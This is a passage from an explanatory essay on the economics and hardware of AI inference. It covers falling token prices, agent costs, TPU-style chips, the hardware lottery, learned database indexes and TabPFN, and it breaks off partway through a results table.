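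Some of the recent fall in token prices may not last. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged in 2026 while the cost of renting chips rose, and attributes the drop to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If providers are selling tokens at a loss, they may eventually have to charge more. But Gundlach and colleagues found that prices had fallen almost as fast for open models, which many companies compete to run at thin profit margins. At least until late 2025, most of the decline therefore probably came from real savings.

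### More tokens for each task

Completing a task can cost more even as tokens get cheaper, because the network may use many more of them. *The price of AI is not the cost of AI* (Bellio, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The assistant searches the code, reads documentation, writes a fix and runs a test. When the test fails, it looks up more information and tries again.

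Agents are expensive partly because the model rereads the whole record of its work at every step. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 300 of them written by the model. The final record is 40,000 tokens long, but the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens in total. At Opus 5.5's list price, the job costs $1.80, while a single request with 2,000 tokens of input and 300 of output costs 1.4 cents. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which can reduce the agent's bill considerably, but the gap is still large. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026), a company blog post, says coding and research agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat reply. It also says the same task can take 30 times as many tokens on one run as on another, which makes budgeting difficult.

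The best results have become more expensive too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending. At the extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Across all the models in Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, apparently because larger models and longer reasoning offset the fall in token prices.

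These results are consistent with the 13-fold annual fall because they don't hold performance fixed. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter gives an example that does. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only roughly 3-fold. The newsletter was a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had argued that training models to reason for longer creates a lasting expense, since users pay for the reasoning every time. Epoch AI agreed that new abilities are often expensive at first, but expected the cost of each one to fall quickly.

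Spending on a network can also rise because it is doing larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from a rise in computing cost relative to what a person would charge for the same task. An agent that spends $50 on work a person would do for $2,000 is still cheap. Rising spending is a bad sign only when it keeps growing as a share of the human cost.

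Customers have some control over what they pay. Phillips quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who says the businesses using AI the most are slowing their spending the fastest, because a fairly cheap model can now do much of the work.

### The 2021 case for expensive inference

In 2021, a forum writer suggested that once someone had trained a model as capable as a person, running huge numbers of copies might be the expensive part. Some people who followed AI had assumed it would be cheap. At the time, OpenAI charged 6 cents for GPT-3, its largest language model, to write 750 words. If cost grew in proportion to size, a model with 1,000 times as many weights would cost $60 for the same length, about as much as a good human writer. Transforming the economy might take billions of copies, which would require many more supercomputers. The writer was unsure how far better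 efficiency would offset these costs.

Critics replied that the price of GPT-3 was a poor guide to what it cost to run. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and used about two operations per weight for each token, so processing 750 words, or about 1,000 tokens, took about 350 trillion operations. Hardware that could do 100 trillion operations a second rented for less than $1 an hour, so those operations cost about a tenth of a cent. This estimate ignores the time spent fetching weights, but it still suggests that OpenAI could have cut its price a lot. Critics also expected developers to distil large models into small, cheap ones. The writer doubted this would help enough, because in one experiment a model a fifth of the size had lost most of the large model's advantage.

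The critics were right about price. At the October 2026 rates, 750 words cost 2 cents from Claude Opus 5.5 and about a tenth of a cent from GPT-5.6 Luna, and both write far better than GPT-3 did. Much of the extra cost came from models writing more words, whereas the writer had assumed that better models would have to be proportionally larger and more expensive per word. For the hardest problems, the cost went well past $60 a task, but it soon fell. At a 13-fold price drop each year, a $60 task costs $4.62 after one year and 36 cents after two.

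The warning about hardware has held up better. Companies have had to build enormous data centres to run these models, and the rise in chip rental prices during 2026 suggests that demand still exceeds supply. High inference costs seem to delay widespread use of a new ability by a year or two rather than prevent it.

### What makes a task worth automating

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg and colleagues studied which computer-vision tasks US businesses would save money by automating. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a system would have to be, then compared the estimated cost of building and running such a system with the wages it would save. At the costs of the time, automation would have saved money on tasks that accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks.

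One example from Svanberg and colleagues was a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of their time checking the quality of food. A camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. The main assumption was that each business would pay for a system adapted to its own task, which left small firms with too little work to spread the cost over. Svanberg and colleagues recognised that the 23% share would rise if costs fell or if one supplier served many firms, and both have since happened. A general-purpose model can now examine a photograph of a loaf for a fraction of a cent, with no training on that bakery's bread, though someone still has to install the camera and act on the result. The 23% is therefore best read as an estimate for custom-built systems.

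Once the cost of setting up is small, a network pays when

running cost + checking cost + (error rate × cost of an error)

is lower than the same sum for the alternative. Suppose a company has a million invoices to enter. A clerk takes two minutes over each at $30 an hour, so the labour costs $1 per invoice. The clerk gets 1% wrong, and each mistake costs $20 to find and put right. A network reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300. If a person checks its output, that takes 30 seconds per invoice and catches four mistakes in five. Apart from the token prices, all these figures are assumptions.

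| Method | Running cost | Checking | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, 1% wrong | $1,000,000 | – | $200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Opus 5.5, 5% wrong, unchecked | $14,000 | – | $1,000,000 | $1,014,000 |
| Luna, 5% wrong, unchecked | $760 | – | $1,000,000 | $1,000,760 |
| Opus 5.5, 5% wrong, checked | $14,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 | $464,000 |
| Opus 5.5, 1% wrong, unchecked | $14,000 | – | $200,000 | $214,000 |

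Switching from Opus to Luna cuts the running cost by 95% but the total cost by only 1.3%. Misreading 662 more invoices in the million than Opus did would cancel Luna's saving. Bellio makes the same point about cheap models that need extra corrections. By contrast, reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% cuts the total cost by 79%.

Spending 25 cents to check each invoice is worthwhile only if the check prevents more than 25 cents of errors per invoice on average. With these numbers, that happens when the network gets more than about 1.6% of invoices wrong. Uber's much stricter condition for dropping its check makes sense if a wrong payment costs the company far more than $20.

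An unchecked network costs less overall than the clerk if its error rate is below the clerk's error rate plus the saving in running cost divided by the cost of an error. Here that limit is 1% + $0.986/$20, or 5.9%. If an error costs $500, the limit is 1.2%. The more expensive the errors, the closer the network has to come to the clerk's accuracy, and making tokens free would hardly change these limits.

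Cheaper inference does change the answer when the network's running cost is a large part of the total. Suppose that for some invoices an agent has to look up the original order and search old emails, which takes the 20 steps described earlier. If a clerk could do the same work for $1.20 per invoice, including the cost of mistakes, the agent would be too expensive at $1.80 even if it made no mistakes. If the price of inference fell 13-fold, the agent would cost 14 cents per invoice, and it could get about 5% of these invoices wrong before the clerk became cheaper.

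Price also decides whether to use a large network when there are many items and each is worth little. A large company's computers may record a billion events a day. At 100 tokens of input and one of output for each event, reading them all would cost about $420,000 a day with Opus 5.5 and $21,000 with Luna. No company would pay people to read a billion log entries, so the alternative is a keyword search, which costs almost nothing but misses whatever nobody thought to search for.

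## Chips built for neural networks

The cost of a token depends heavily on the chip that produces it. An ordinary central processor (CPU) can run any program, so it needs a lot of circuitry to control which operation comes next. Running a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition in a fixed order, so a chip that does only this can leave out most of that circuitry. The best-documented example is the first tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google put into its data centres in 2015.

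*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Google had discussed special chips since 2006 but saw little point in them, because the few programs that would benefit could run almost free on spare capacity. That changed in 2013, when the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks would require its data centres to double. Google's slides about the chip, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, give a higher figure of two to three times the whole fleet if the company used only CPUs. Google aimed to get ten times the performance of graphics processors (GPUs) for the same money, and had the chip running 15 months after starting work. It soon used the chip for much more than speech, including parts of its search ranking,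 its translation service and AlphaGo.

### A small multiplication, tick by tick

Most of the computation in a network layer is matrix multiplication, multiplying many inputs by many weights and adding up the results. For example, a layer might have two inputs and two units, where unit A has the weights 2 and 4 and unit B has the weights 1 and 6. If the inputs are 3 and 5, A's sum is 2×3 + 4×5 = 26 and B's is 1×3 + 6×5 = 33.

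A TPU-style grid would do this with four cells in a square, each holding one weight. A's weights go in the left column and B's in the right. The first input enters the top row from the left, and the second enters the bottom row one clock tick later. At each tick, a cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds the total from the cell above, and passes the new total down and the input to the right. A second pair of inputs, 1 and 2, can follow immediately.

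| Tick | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 1) | Bottom left (weight 4) | Bottom right (weight 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2×3 = 6 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2×1 = 2 | 1×3 = 3 | 6 + 4×5 = **26** | – |
| 3 | – | 1×1 = 1 | 2 + 4×2 = **10** | 3 + 6×5 = **33** |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1 + 6×2 = **13** |

The finished sums, in bold, come out at the bottom. The real grid has 256 rows and 256 columns, or 65,536 cells, and its clock ticks 700 million times a second. With every cell doing one multiplication and one addition per tick, the grid performs about 92 trillion operations a second.

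Reading a number from a large memory takes much more energy than multiplying it, so the grid saves energy by letting the chip read each input once and use it in 256 cells. Google also rounded the weights to 8-bit whole numbers. Multiplying these takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area needed for 16-bit floating-point numbers.

A bigger grid would not have helped. One of Google's networks used a 600-by-600 block of weights, which the chip had to cut into nine tiles, some of them partly empty. A 512-by-512 grid would have needed four tiles, but each would have taken four times as long, so the job would have taken 32 microseconds instead of 18.

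### How much faster the first TPU was

Jouppi and colleagues at Google compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same data centres, using six networks that represented 95% of the company's demand for inference. In each range below, the lower figure is the unweighted average across the six networks, and the higher figure is weighted by how much Google used each one.

| | Compared with the CPU | Compared with the GPU |
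|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 14.5 to 29.2 times | 13.2 to 15.3 times |
| Performance per watt, whole server | 17 to 34 times | 14 to 16 times |

Individual networks differed widely from these averages. One image network ran 71 times as fast on the TPU as on the CPU, while one of the two recurrent networks, a type then common in language work, ran only 1.2 times as fast, no better than on the GPU. The chip could do arithmetic much faster than its memory could supply weights. To stay busy, the grid needed to do about 1,350 operations per byte of weights fetched, but that recurrent network required only 96. On average, the grid spent 43% of its time waiting for weights. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving the TPU the GPU's faster memory would have roughly tripled its output.

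The TPU also did well because Google's users needed answers quickly. The developers of one network required 99% of responses within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the GPU could process only 16 requests at a time, which gave 37% of its maximum output. The TPU could process 200 at a time and reached 80% of its maximum. It lacked the features that make other processors faster on average but less predictable, such as guessing which instruction comes next.

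The TPU's energy savings depended on keeping it busy. At a tenth of full load on one of the image networks, it still drew 88% of its full-load power, compared with 56% for the CPU.

### Warden's guess

Pete Warden, an engineer who built image recognition software, guessed in *What does the future hold for deep learning?* (2014) that it might be five or ten years before chips built for neural networks made commercial sense, "not two or three". Google was working on the TPU at the time and had it running in about a year.

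His reasons were sensible, though. He expected the algorithms to keep changing, which would make it risky to fix them in a chip. Language models now use a design called the transformer instead of the recurrent networks that Google was running in 2016, but transformers also consist mainly of matrix multiplications, so the same kind of grid suits them. Warden was right that GPUs were already very good at this arithmetic, but with Google's response limits the K80 was only 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast as the CPU. He also worried about the delay in moving data between the CPU and a special chip. In Google's tests this took between 11% and 76% as long as the TPU's own work, depending on the network, which slowed the system but by far too little to cancel the gain.

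Warden's forecast of five to ten years was fairly good for everyone except Google. Warden was thinking about a market in which people buy chips, and Google was its own customer. It knew it would have enough work to fill the chips, and it didn't have to persuade anyone else to rewrite their software. Google began renting TPUs to other companies in 2018, four years after Warden's post. With the current generation, Ironwood, it has for the first time competed for other companies' inference work by selling chips as well as renting them, according to SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026).

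### The chips of late 2026

#### Graphics processors

GPUs remain the most common choice. They can train and run nearly any kind of neural network, and can also do other work, such as simulating the climate. This flexibility requires circuitry that a given network may not need. However, Nvidia has built matrix-multiplying units into its data-centre GPUs since 2017, so GPUs and specialised chips are no longer sharply distinct.

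How fast these chips are improving is hard to say because it depends so much on the test. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives Nvidia's own account of a test in which agents ran on Kimi K3, a large open model, and each user had to get at least 50 tokens a second. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system produced about 410 tokens a second per kilowatt, a provisional result, compared with about 37 for the previous generation, GB300. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens would cost about 7 cents on the new system and 75 cents on the old one.

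*MLPerf Inference v6.1* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reported that Vera Rubin was only 95% faster than GB300 in an earlier round of tests from the same industry body. The elevenfold gain in the agent test is in performance per watt at one particular speed. To reach that speed, the GB300 system handled only 48 requests on 48 chips, while Vera Rubin handled 1,024 on 32. Customers who can accept slower answers would probably see a smaller difference.

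#### Tensor processing units and other inference chips

Ironwood still multiplies matrices on 256-by-256 grids, but its memory is more than 200 times as fast as the first TPU's. Google Cloud lists the speed as 7.4 trillion bytes a second.

In Epoch AI's figures for chips sold in late 2025, the TPU generation before Ironwood offered about 2.5 times as much computing performance per dollar as GB300. That measure leaves out memory and communication between chips, which often limit a chip's performance on language models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on both, as well as on arithmetic.

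Tests with real models show a smaller lead. At 100 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* puts the cost of a million tokens at 18.1 cents on Ironwood, 22.2 cents on Nvidia's B200 GPU and 27.6 cents on its B300. With 256 requests running at once, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 at the prices outside customers pay. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* raises that to 77% using Google's own costs, which implies Google can produce a token for about 15% less than its customers can.

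In November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) added tests in which agents worked through long tasks. On the open model GLM-5.2, Ironwood produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, the B300 and an AMD chip when all four stored numbers at the same precision. Nvidia's chips were still cheaper when they used a coarser four-bit format, which lost some accuracy. These are third-party tests, but outside companies submitted some of the results, and the dollar figures are based on estimates of the cost of owning and running the hardware.

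A business that chooses TPUs gives up some convenience. In September, the most popular programs for serving open models could run new models on Nvidia hardware the day they were released, while Google was still adapting its software one model at a time.

OpenAI's Jalapeño is even more specialized, because OpenAI designed it only to run language models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, tested it at OpenAI's invitation and found that, on several leading open models, it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*, it produces up to 1.9 times as much output per kilowatt as a leading Nvidia GPU.

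#### Weights in on-chip memory

The chips described so far keep most of a large model's weights in separate memory beside the processor. Cerebras and Groq instead put them in memory on the chip itself, which is much faster but takes up a lot of room. A Cerebras processor is the size of a whole silicon wafer and holds 44 billion bytes. *InferBench*, an anonymous set of notes on chip design, points out that this is enough for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, but not for one with 70 billion. A model with 400 billion weights would need at least ten of these processors even at one byte per weight. *InferBench* puts the power use of each processor at about 15 kilowatts.

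Some customers evidently think the speed is worth it. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that Cerebras serves some of OpenAI's models and that Nvidia absorbed Groq in a $20 billion deal. Nvidia says a system based on Groq's design is already in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

#### One model built into the circuit

Taalas goes further and builds the weights into the circuit, so the chip never has to fetch them. Its first chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that, by Taalas's own figures, the chip produces 16,960 tokens a second on about 200 watts. Taalas says this is about 48 times as fast as Nvidia's GPUs and 8.5 times as fast as Cerebras, which implies roughly 350 tokens a second for Nvidia and 2,000 for Cerebras.

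The chip can run only that model, with small adjustments, so a customer who wants a better model has to wait for a new chip. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported that AMD agreed in August to buy the company, so AMD presumably expects some customers to keep the same model for years. That is plausible for a task like reading clean invoices, where a model may already be good enough, but much less so for writing software, where a two-year-old model is now far behind the best.

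#### Low-power units in phones

Most new phones have a small neural network processor that shares the phone's memory and battery, which limits the size of the models it can run. Suppose a phone can read 60 billion bytes a second from memory. A model with 3 billion weights, rounded to half a byte each, takes up 1.5 billion bytes, so the phone could produce at most 40 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. With a 20-billion-weight model, it could produce at most six tokens a second, and most phones would have little memory left for anything else.

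Someone who runs a model on a phone gives up the abilities of a larger model, but pays nothing per token, needs no connection and can keep private data on the device. Phones are harder to compare than data-centre chips, partly because independent testing started later. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, scheduled its portable-device benchmark for August 2026.

### The hardware lottery

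Specialised chips make some research ideas easier to try than others. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Networks with many layers became practical only after researchers started using GPUs, which engineers had developed for graphics and video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

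Hooker worries that neural network designs suited to current chips are gaining a growing advantage over other designs. Her main example is the capsule network, which is meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles more reliably. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of its steps aren't ordinary matrix multiplications. A researcher with a fixed budget can therefore run far fewer experiments on capsule networks than on standard ones, and may abandon them before finding out how good they are.

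The first TPU had a similar limitation. Engineers can often set many of a network's weights to zero without losing much accuracy. If 90% of the weights are zero and scattered at random, 90% of the multiplications are unnecessary. But in the grid above, a cell with a weight of zero still takes up a place and uses a tick, so the TPU would have run such a network no faster. Jouppi and colleagues wrote that they left out support for these networks to finish the chip sooner.

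The usual reply is that nearly all current work fits the chips. Hooker accepts much of this. She calls matrix multiplication a safe target because so many commercial systems depend on it, and says that betting heavily on specialised hardware makes sense for anyone who thinks future breakthroughs will come from larger networks and more data. Language models have since provided much more evidence for that view. The differences between chips also seem to matter less than they might. In tests by Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, TPUs were competitive even at running a Meta model tailored to GPUs.

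One weakness of the reply is that current work would fit the chips even if Hooker were right. Researchers choose ideas they can afford to test, so nobody can tell from the popularity of transformers how many better designs they passed over. The lottery still favors wider use of large neural networks, because it makes them cheaper relative to any rival that needs different hardware. A rival would have to be considerably better before people switched.

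### What faster chips open up

**Fast responses** are the clearest gain. The 20-step agent described earlier has to write 6,000 tokens in sequence. Not counting the time its tools need, that takes a minute at 100 tokens a second, three seconds at 2,000 and about a third of a second at Taalas's speed. A person phoning a booking system won't wait a minute, but might not notice three seconds if the system says something in the meantime. Such speed usually means that fewer users share each chip, a trade-off that Tom's Hardware describes as a choice of two from "fast, big, or cheap".

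Cheaper chips also make very large jobs affordable. By the earlier estimate, reading a billion log entries a day with a low-cost model costs about $21,000 a day, or $7.7 million a year. If better hardware cut that tenfold and providers passed on the saving, the annual bill would fall to about $770,000, which a large company might well pay.

Neural networks running on phones and other small devices can also handle tasks where the data must stay on site or the connection is unreliable, such as transcribing a doctor's notes inside a hospital or translating a conversation on a mountain.

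A faster chip helps much less when people avoid using a network for a task because of its errors. In the invoice example, running the network was already about 1% of the total cost when nobody checked its output. Cheap computing can help indirectly, because a company can have a network read each invoice three times and take the majority answer. If each reading is wrong 5% of the time and the mistakes are independent, two or more readings will be wrong only 0.7% of the time, which might be good enough to drop the human check. But the mistakes usually aren't independent, since a smudged 3 that looks like an 8 is likely to be misread all three times.

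Hardware can't supply missing data either. If a hospital has only 200 scans of a rare disease, faster chips shorten the training but don't give the network more scans to learn from. When a bank has to give a reason for refusing a loan, or a doctor has to sign a diagnosis, someone must have enough evidence to take responsibility for the decision, however quickly the network produced it.

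## Database lookup and prediction from tables

Faster chips help least with tasks that an ordinary processor already finishes in less than a millionth of a second, such as finding a record in a database. Predicting an outcome from a table, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, is slower and less certain, but programmers also had a method for this that worked well and took little computation before large networks existed. Large networks have made almost no progress in database lookup, but they now outperform the older prediction method on many small and medium-sized tables.

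### Finding a record by its key

A database stores each record under a key, such as a customer number or a timestamp. The software has to find the record that matches a given key, or all the records in a range of keys, such as the orders placed in March. If the records are sorted by key, it can use binary search, which compares the given key with the middle record's key, discards the half that can't contain a match, and repeats. This takes about 20 comparisons for a million records, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

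Those comparisons read keys scattered across memory, and fetching a key takes longer than comparing it. Many databases therefore use a B-tree, which groups keys into pages. With 100 keys to a page, the top page narrows 100 million records to a million, the next page to 10,000, the third to 100, and the fourth gives the record. The processor can keep the top pages in its fastest memory because every search uses them. When new keys fill a page, the software splits it in two.

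Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, pointed out that a B-tree is already a kind of predictive model. It takes a key and returns a position that is right to within one page, so any other model with a guaranteed limit on its error could do the same job. In a sorted list, a key's position depends only on how many keys come before it:

position ≈ N × F(key)

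Here N is the number of records and F(key) is the share of keys below this one.

Suppose a shop has a million customers, numbered from 1,000,000 to 1,999,999 without gaps. If the customer number is the key, a record's position is its key minus 1,000,000. If the numbers instead run up to 5,000,000 and only about one in four is in use, a line can estimate the position as (key − 1,000,000) ÷ 4. This puts customer 3,000,000 at position 500,000, which will be slightly off because the gaps are uneven. When engineers build the index, they can apply this formula to every key and note the largest error. If that is 250 positions, the record must be somewhere from 499,750 to 500,250, and a binary search of those 501 positions takes at most nine comparisons.

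The lookup returns an exact result even though the model's predictions are approximate. The engineers tested every stored key, so none can fall outside the error limit. This guarantee holds only until someone adds a record, which shifts every later record by one position.

A single line rarely fits 200 million real keys well, so Kraska and colleagues used two stages. A top model makes a rough guess, which selects one of many thousands of small models, each covering a short stretch of keys. On the longitudes of about 200 million map features, a version with 100,000 small models found a record in 82 nanoseconds and used 1.53 megabytes, compared with 265 nanoseconds and 13.11 megabytes for the fastest B-tree. The difference in speed was smaller on a university's web logs, where timestamps bunch around classes and holidays. There the learned index took 144 nanoseconds and the B-tree 260. With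 text keys, the best learned index took 1,155 nanoseconds and the best B-tree 1,247.

### Why the models stayed small

The learned database work that Karpathy cited in *Software 2.0* began with a neural network that was much slower than a B-tree. The network had two layers of 32 units and took at least 80,000 nanoseconds per prediction, compared with about 300 for the B-tree. Much of that time was overhead from general-purpose software, and the researchers later got simple models down to about 30 nanoseconds.

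Even without the overhead, a network can do very little arithmetic in the time a B-tree lookup takes. Kraska and colleagues estimated that a processor can do about 400 operations in the time it takes to search one B-tree page in its fast memory, or about 1,600 for a four-page search. The network with two layers of 32 units has nearly 1,100 weights and needs about 2,200 operations, so it would be slower than the tree even if its predictions were perfect. The language model with 20 billion weights in the earlier example took 10 milliseconds just to read its weights, enough time for almost 38,000 B-tree lookups.

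Kraska and colleagues hoped that GPUs and TPUs would eventually make the arithmetic take almost no time. They acknowledged that sending a key to a separate chip and getting the answer back took too long, though handling many keys together would help. On ordinary processors, they got the best results with straight lines in the second stage. Each line has only two learned numbers, a and b. *ALEX* (2019), which describes a learned index that accepts new records, gives the prediction as a × key + b, rounded down.

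Later designers mostly did the same. Wongkham, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Updatable Learned Indexes Ready?*, wrote that every learned index they knew of for keys in a single order was a tree of linear models. Such an index uses machine learning, but even with 100,000 linear models it isn't a large neural network. Al-Mamun, Wang and Aref (2025), in *Learned Indexes From the One-dimensional to the Multi-dimensional Spaces*, classified more than 100 learned indexes and explained that designers choose simple models wherever possible to reduce training time, storage and delay. Designers have enough data to train larger models, since every stored key comes with its correct position.

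### Tests with new records, and use in real databases

The speed advantage held up in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf, Kraska and colleagues, 2020), a broader comparison of well-tuned methods on real data. On Amazon book data, the fastest learned index took 181 nanoseconds per lookup and used 48 megabytes, while a standard B-tree took 482 nanoseconds and used 166 megabytes. A variant called an interpolating B-tree took 447 nanoseconds and used 9 megabytes, but another learned index was both faster and smaller, at 267 nanoseconds and 4 megabytes. A hash table, which calculates a storage place directly from the key, took 94 nanoseconds, but it needed 6.1 gigabytes and can't return a range of records. The learned indexes did poorly on map locations converted to single numbers by a formula, because even short stretches of those keys were too erratic for a simple model.

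Those tests did not add new records. Wongkham and colleagues did, and found that learned indexes still outperformed conventional indexes in more than 80% of their combinations of data and workload, as long as only one process used the index at a time. The memory savings mostly disappeared, because the index needed spare room for new keys and had to store the keys themselves. At best, the learned indexes were 3.2 times smaller. The researchers judged the best design "almost ready".

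Four years later, *Synchronized Rebuilds* (Namuganga and Bindschaedler, 2026) tested 13 indexes in more than 4,000 runs and still found serious problems. Under stress, three of the five learned indexes that allow simultaneous use lost keys or stopped making progress, although two of those three used a substitute for a proprietary maths routine. An index that loses keys is unsuitable for records such as bank accounts, however fast it is. Earlier benchmarks missed the losses because they never checked that new keys were still there.

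They also found long delays in *ALEX*-type indexes, which keep keys in partly empty arrays and rebuild an array when it is 80% full. Every array is 70% full after the initial load, so the arrays all need their first rebuild together, when the number of keys has grown by a factor of 8/7 (from 100 million to about 114 million, for example). In a test with 400 million keys, each rebuild blocked its array for 440 microseconds on average, thousands of times as long as a lookup. Namuganga and Bindschaedler removed most of these delays by rebuilding arrays in the background and holding new keys in a temporary buffer, so standard engineering may solve much of the problem.

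The best-known trial in a commercial system was at Google. In *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database*, Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues (2020) fitted a straight line to the keys in Bigtable, one of the company's main databases, and then stored each record in the block that the line predicted, so the prediction was always correct. Average lookup time fell by 36%, and the system handled 55% more lookups. The gain came from a much smaller index, which meant fewer disk reads. Saving a few nanoseconds of computation would have made little difference, since requests to Bigtable usually take tens of milliseconds or more. The published test used random whole numbers as keys, which suit a straight line unusually well, though early results with other keys were similar.

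These were initial results, and Google did not announce a rollout. Al-Mamun and colleagues wrote that several learned indexes had been integrated into practical systems, but their list includes the Bigtable trial and at least one research prototype. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB* (2026), Vashisth, Kemme and colleagues wrote that learned indexes are "not yet used in production systems". They thought a likely reason was that no learned index handles simultaneous updates and permanent storage as well as a B-tree does.

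Amazon sells a related idea. *Automated Multidimensional Data Layouts in Amazon Redshift* (Ding, Abrams, Kraska and colleagues, 2024) described software that learns from past queries how to arrange a table, for example by putting all US sales together. AWS's *Amazon Redshift announces the general availability of Multidimensional Data Layouts* (2025) reported that queries that repeat the same filters ran up to ten times as fast as with the best single-column sort. A poor arrangement slows queries but doesn't change their answers, so it is much safer to let a model make this choice.

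### Predicting the last column of a table

A bank that wants to predict whether loan applicants will repay starts with a table of past borrowers. Each row is a person, with columns for details such as income, debts and age of the account, and a last column for whether the person repaid. The task is to fill in the last column for new applicants.

Boosted decision trees have been the standard method for years. A decision tree is a short series of tests, such as whether income is below $30,000, that ends in a number. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. Suppose a bank wants to predict how much of a loan it will lose after a default, and the average loss is 40%. The first prediction is 40% for every loan. If secured loans actually lost 20% and unsecured loans 50%, the first tree splits them and finds errors of −20 and +10 points.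 The software typically applies only part of the correction, say a tenth, which gives 38% and 41%. The next tree works on the remaining errors and may split the loans by a different column. These small steps make the trees less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) searched extensively for good settings for both kinds of model and found that trees still predicted better on medium-sized tables of around 10,000 rows, even before counting the networks' slower training. Trees easily handle the sudden jumps often found in tables, such as a rule that changes at a certain income, and the many columns that don't matter. Most of the networks also had to learn each table from scratch. It wasn't obvious what they could carry over from other tables, because a 7 may be a blood reading in one table and a number of missed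 payments in another, whereas a word means much the same thing in every document.

### A network that has practised on invented tables

TabPFN carries over a general method of prediction. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on about 100 million tables that a computer had made up. To make one, the software:

1. draws a random diagram of causes and effects;
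2. feeds random numbers in at the top;
3. transforms them along each arrow with a small network, a decision tree or some other function, and adds noise;
4. picks some points in the diagram as columns and one as the outcome;
5. adds difficulties found in real tables, such as missing values.

The software then hides the outcome in some rows, and training adjusts the network's weights to predict the hidden values from the rest of the table. Because training covers 100 million different tables, the network can only improve its predictions by learning how to work out a pattern from the rows provided.

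A bank that uses TabPFN gives it the whole table of past borrowers together with the new applicants. The network compares each cell with others in its row and then in its column, and produces a probability for each applicant in one pass, without changing its weights. A language model works similarly when a request contains a few worked examples. The 2025 version of TabPFN had 7 million weights for predicting categories and 11 million for predicting numbers, which is near the bottom of the range for a large network.

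Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. It predicted categories better in an average of 2.8 seconds than any of the other methods did after four hours of tuning. Their main measure was the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one. They rescaled this on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst 0. TabPFN averaged 0.939 without tuning, and CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, averaged 0.752. The rescaling makes small differences look large. If three methods score 0.91, 0.90 and 0.85, the second gets 0.83 after rescaling, although it is almost as good as the first. TabPFN also did as well with half the training rows as CatBoost did with all of them.

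### Newer versions and outside tests

TabPFN's makers founded the company Prior Labs, whose *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version with 53 million weights that predicts categories. In the company's own tests on tables with up to a million rows, this version beat boosted trees that had been tuned for eight hours. Outside tests show more mixed results.

The new version, TabPFN-3, performs well on credit data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that it beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much lenders lose.

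Medical results are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes these scores, where higher is better:

| Dataset | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost (boosted trees) | LightGBM (boosted trees) |
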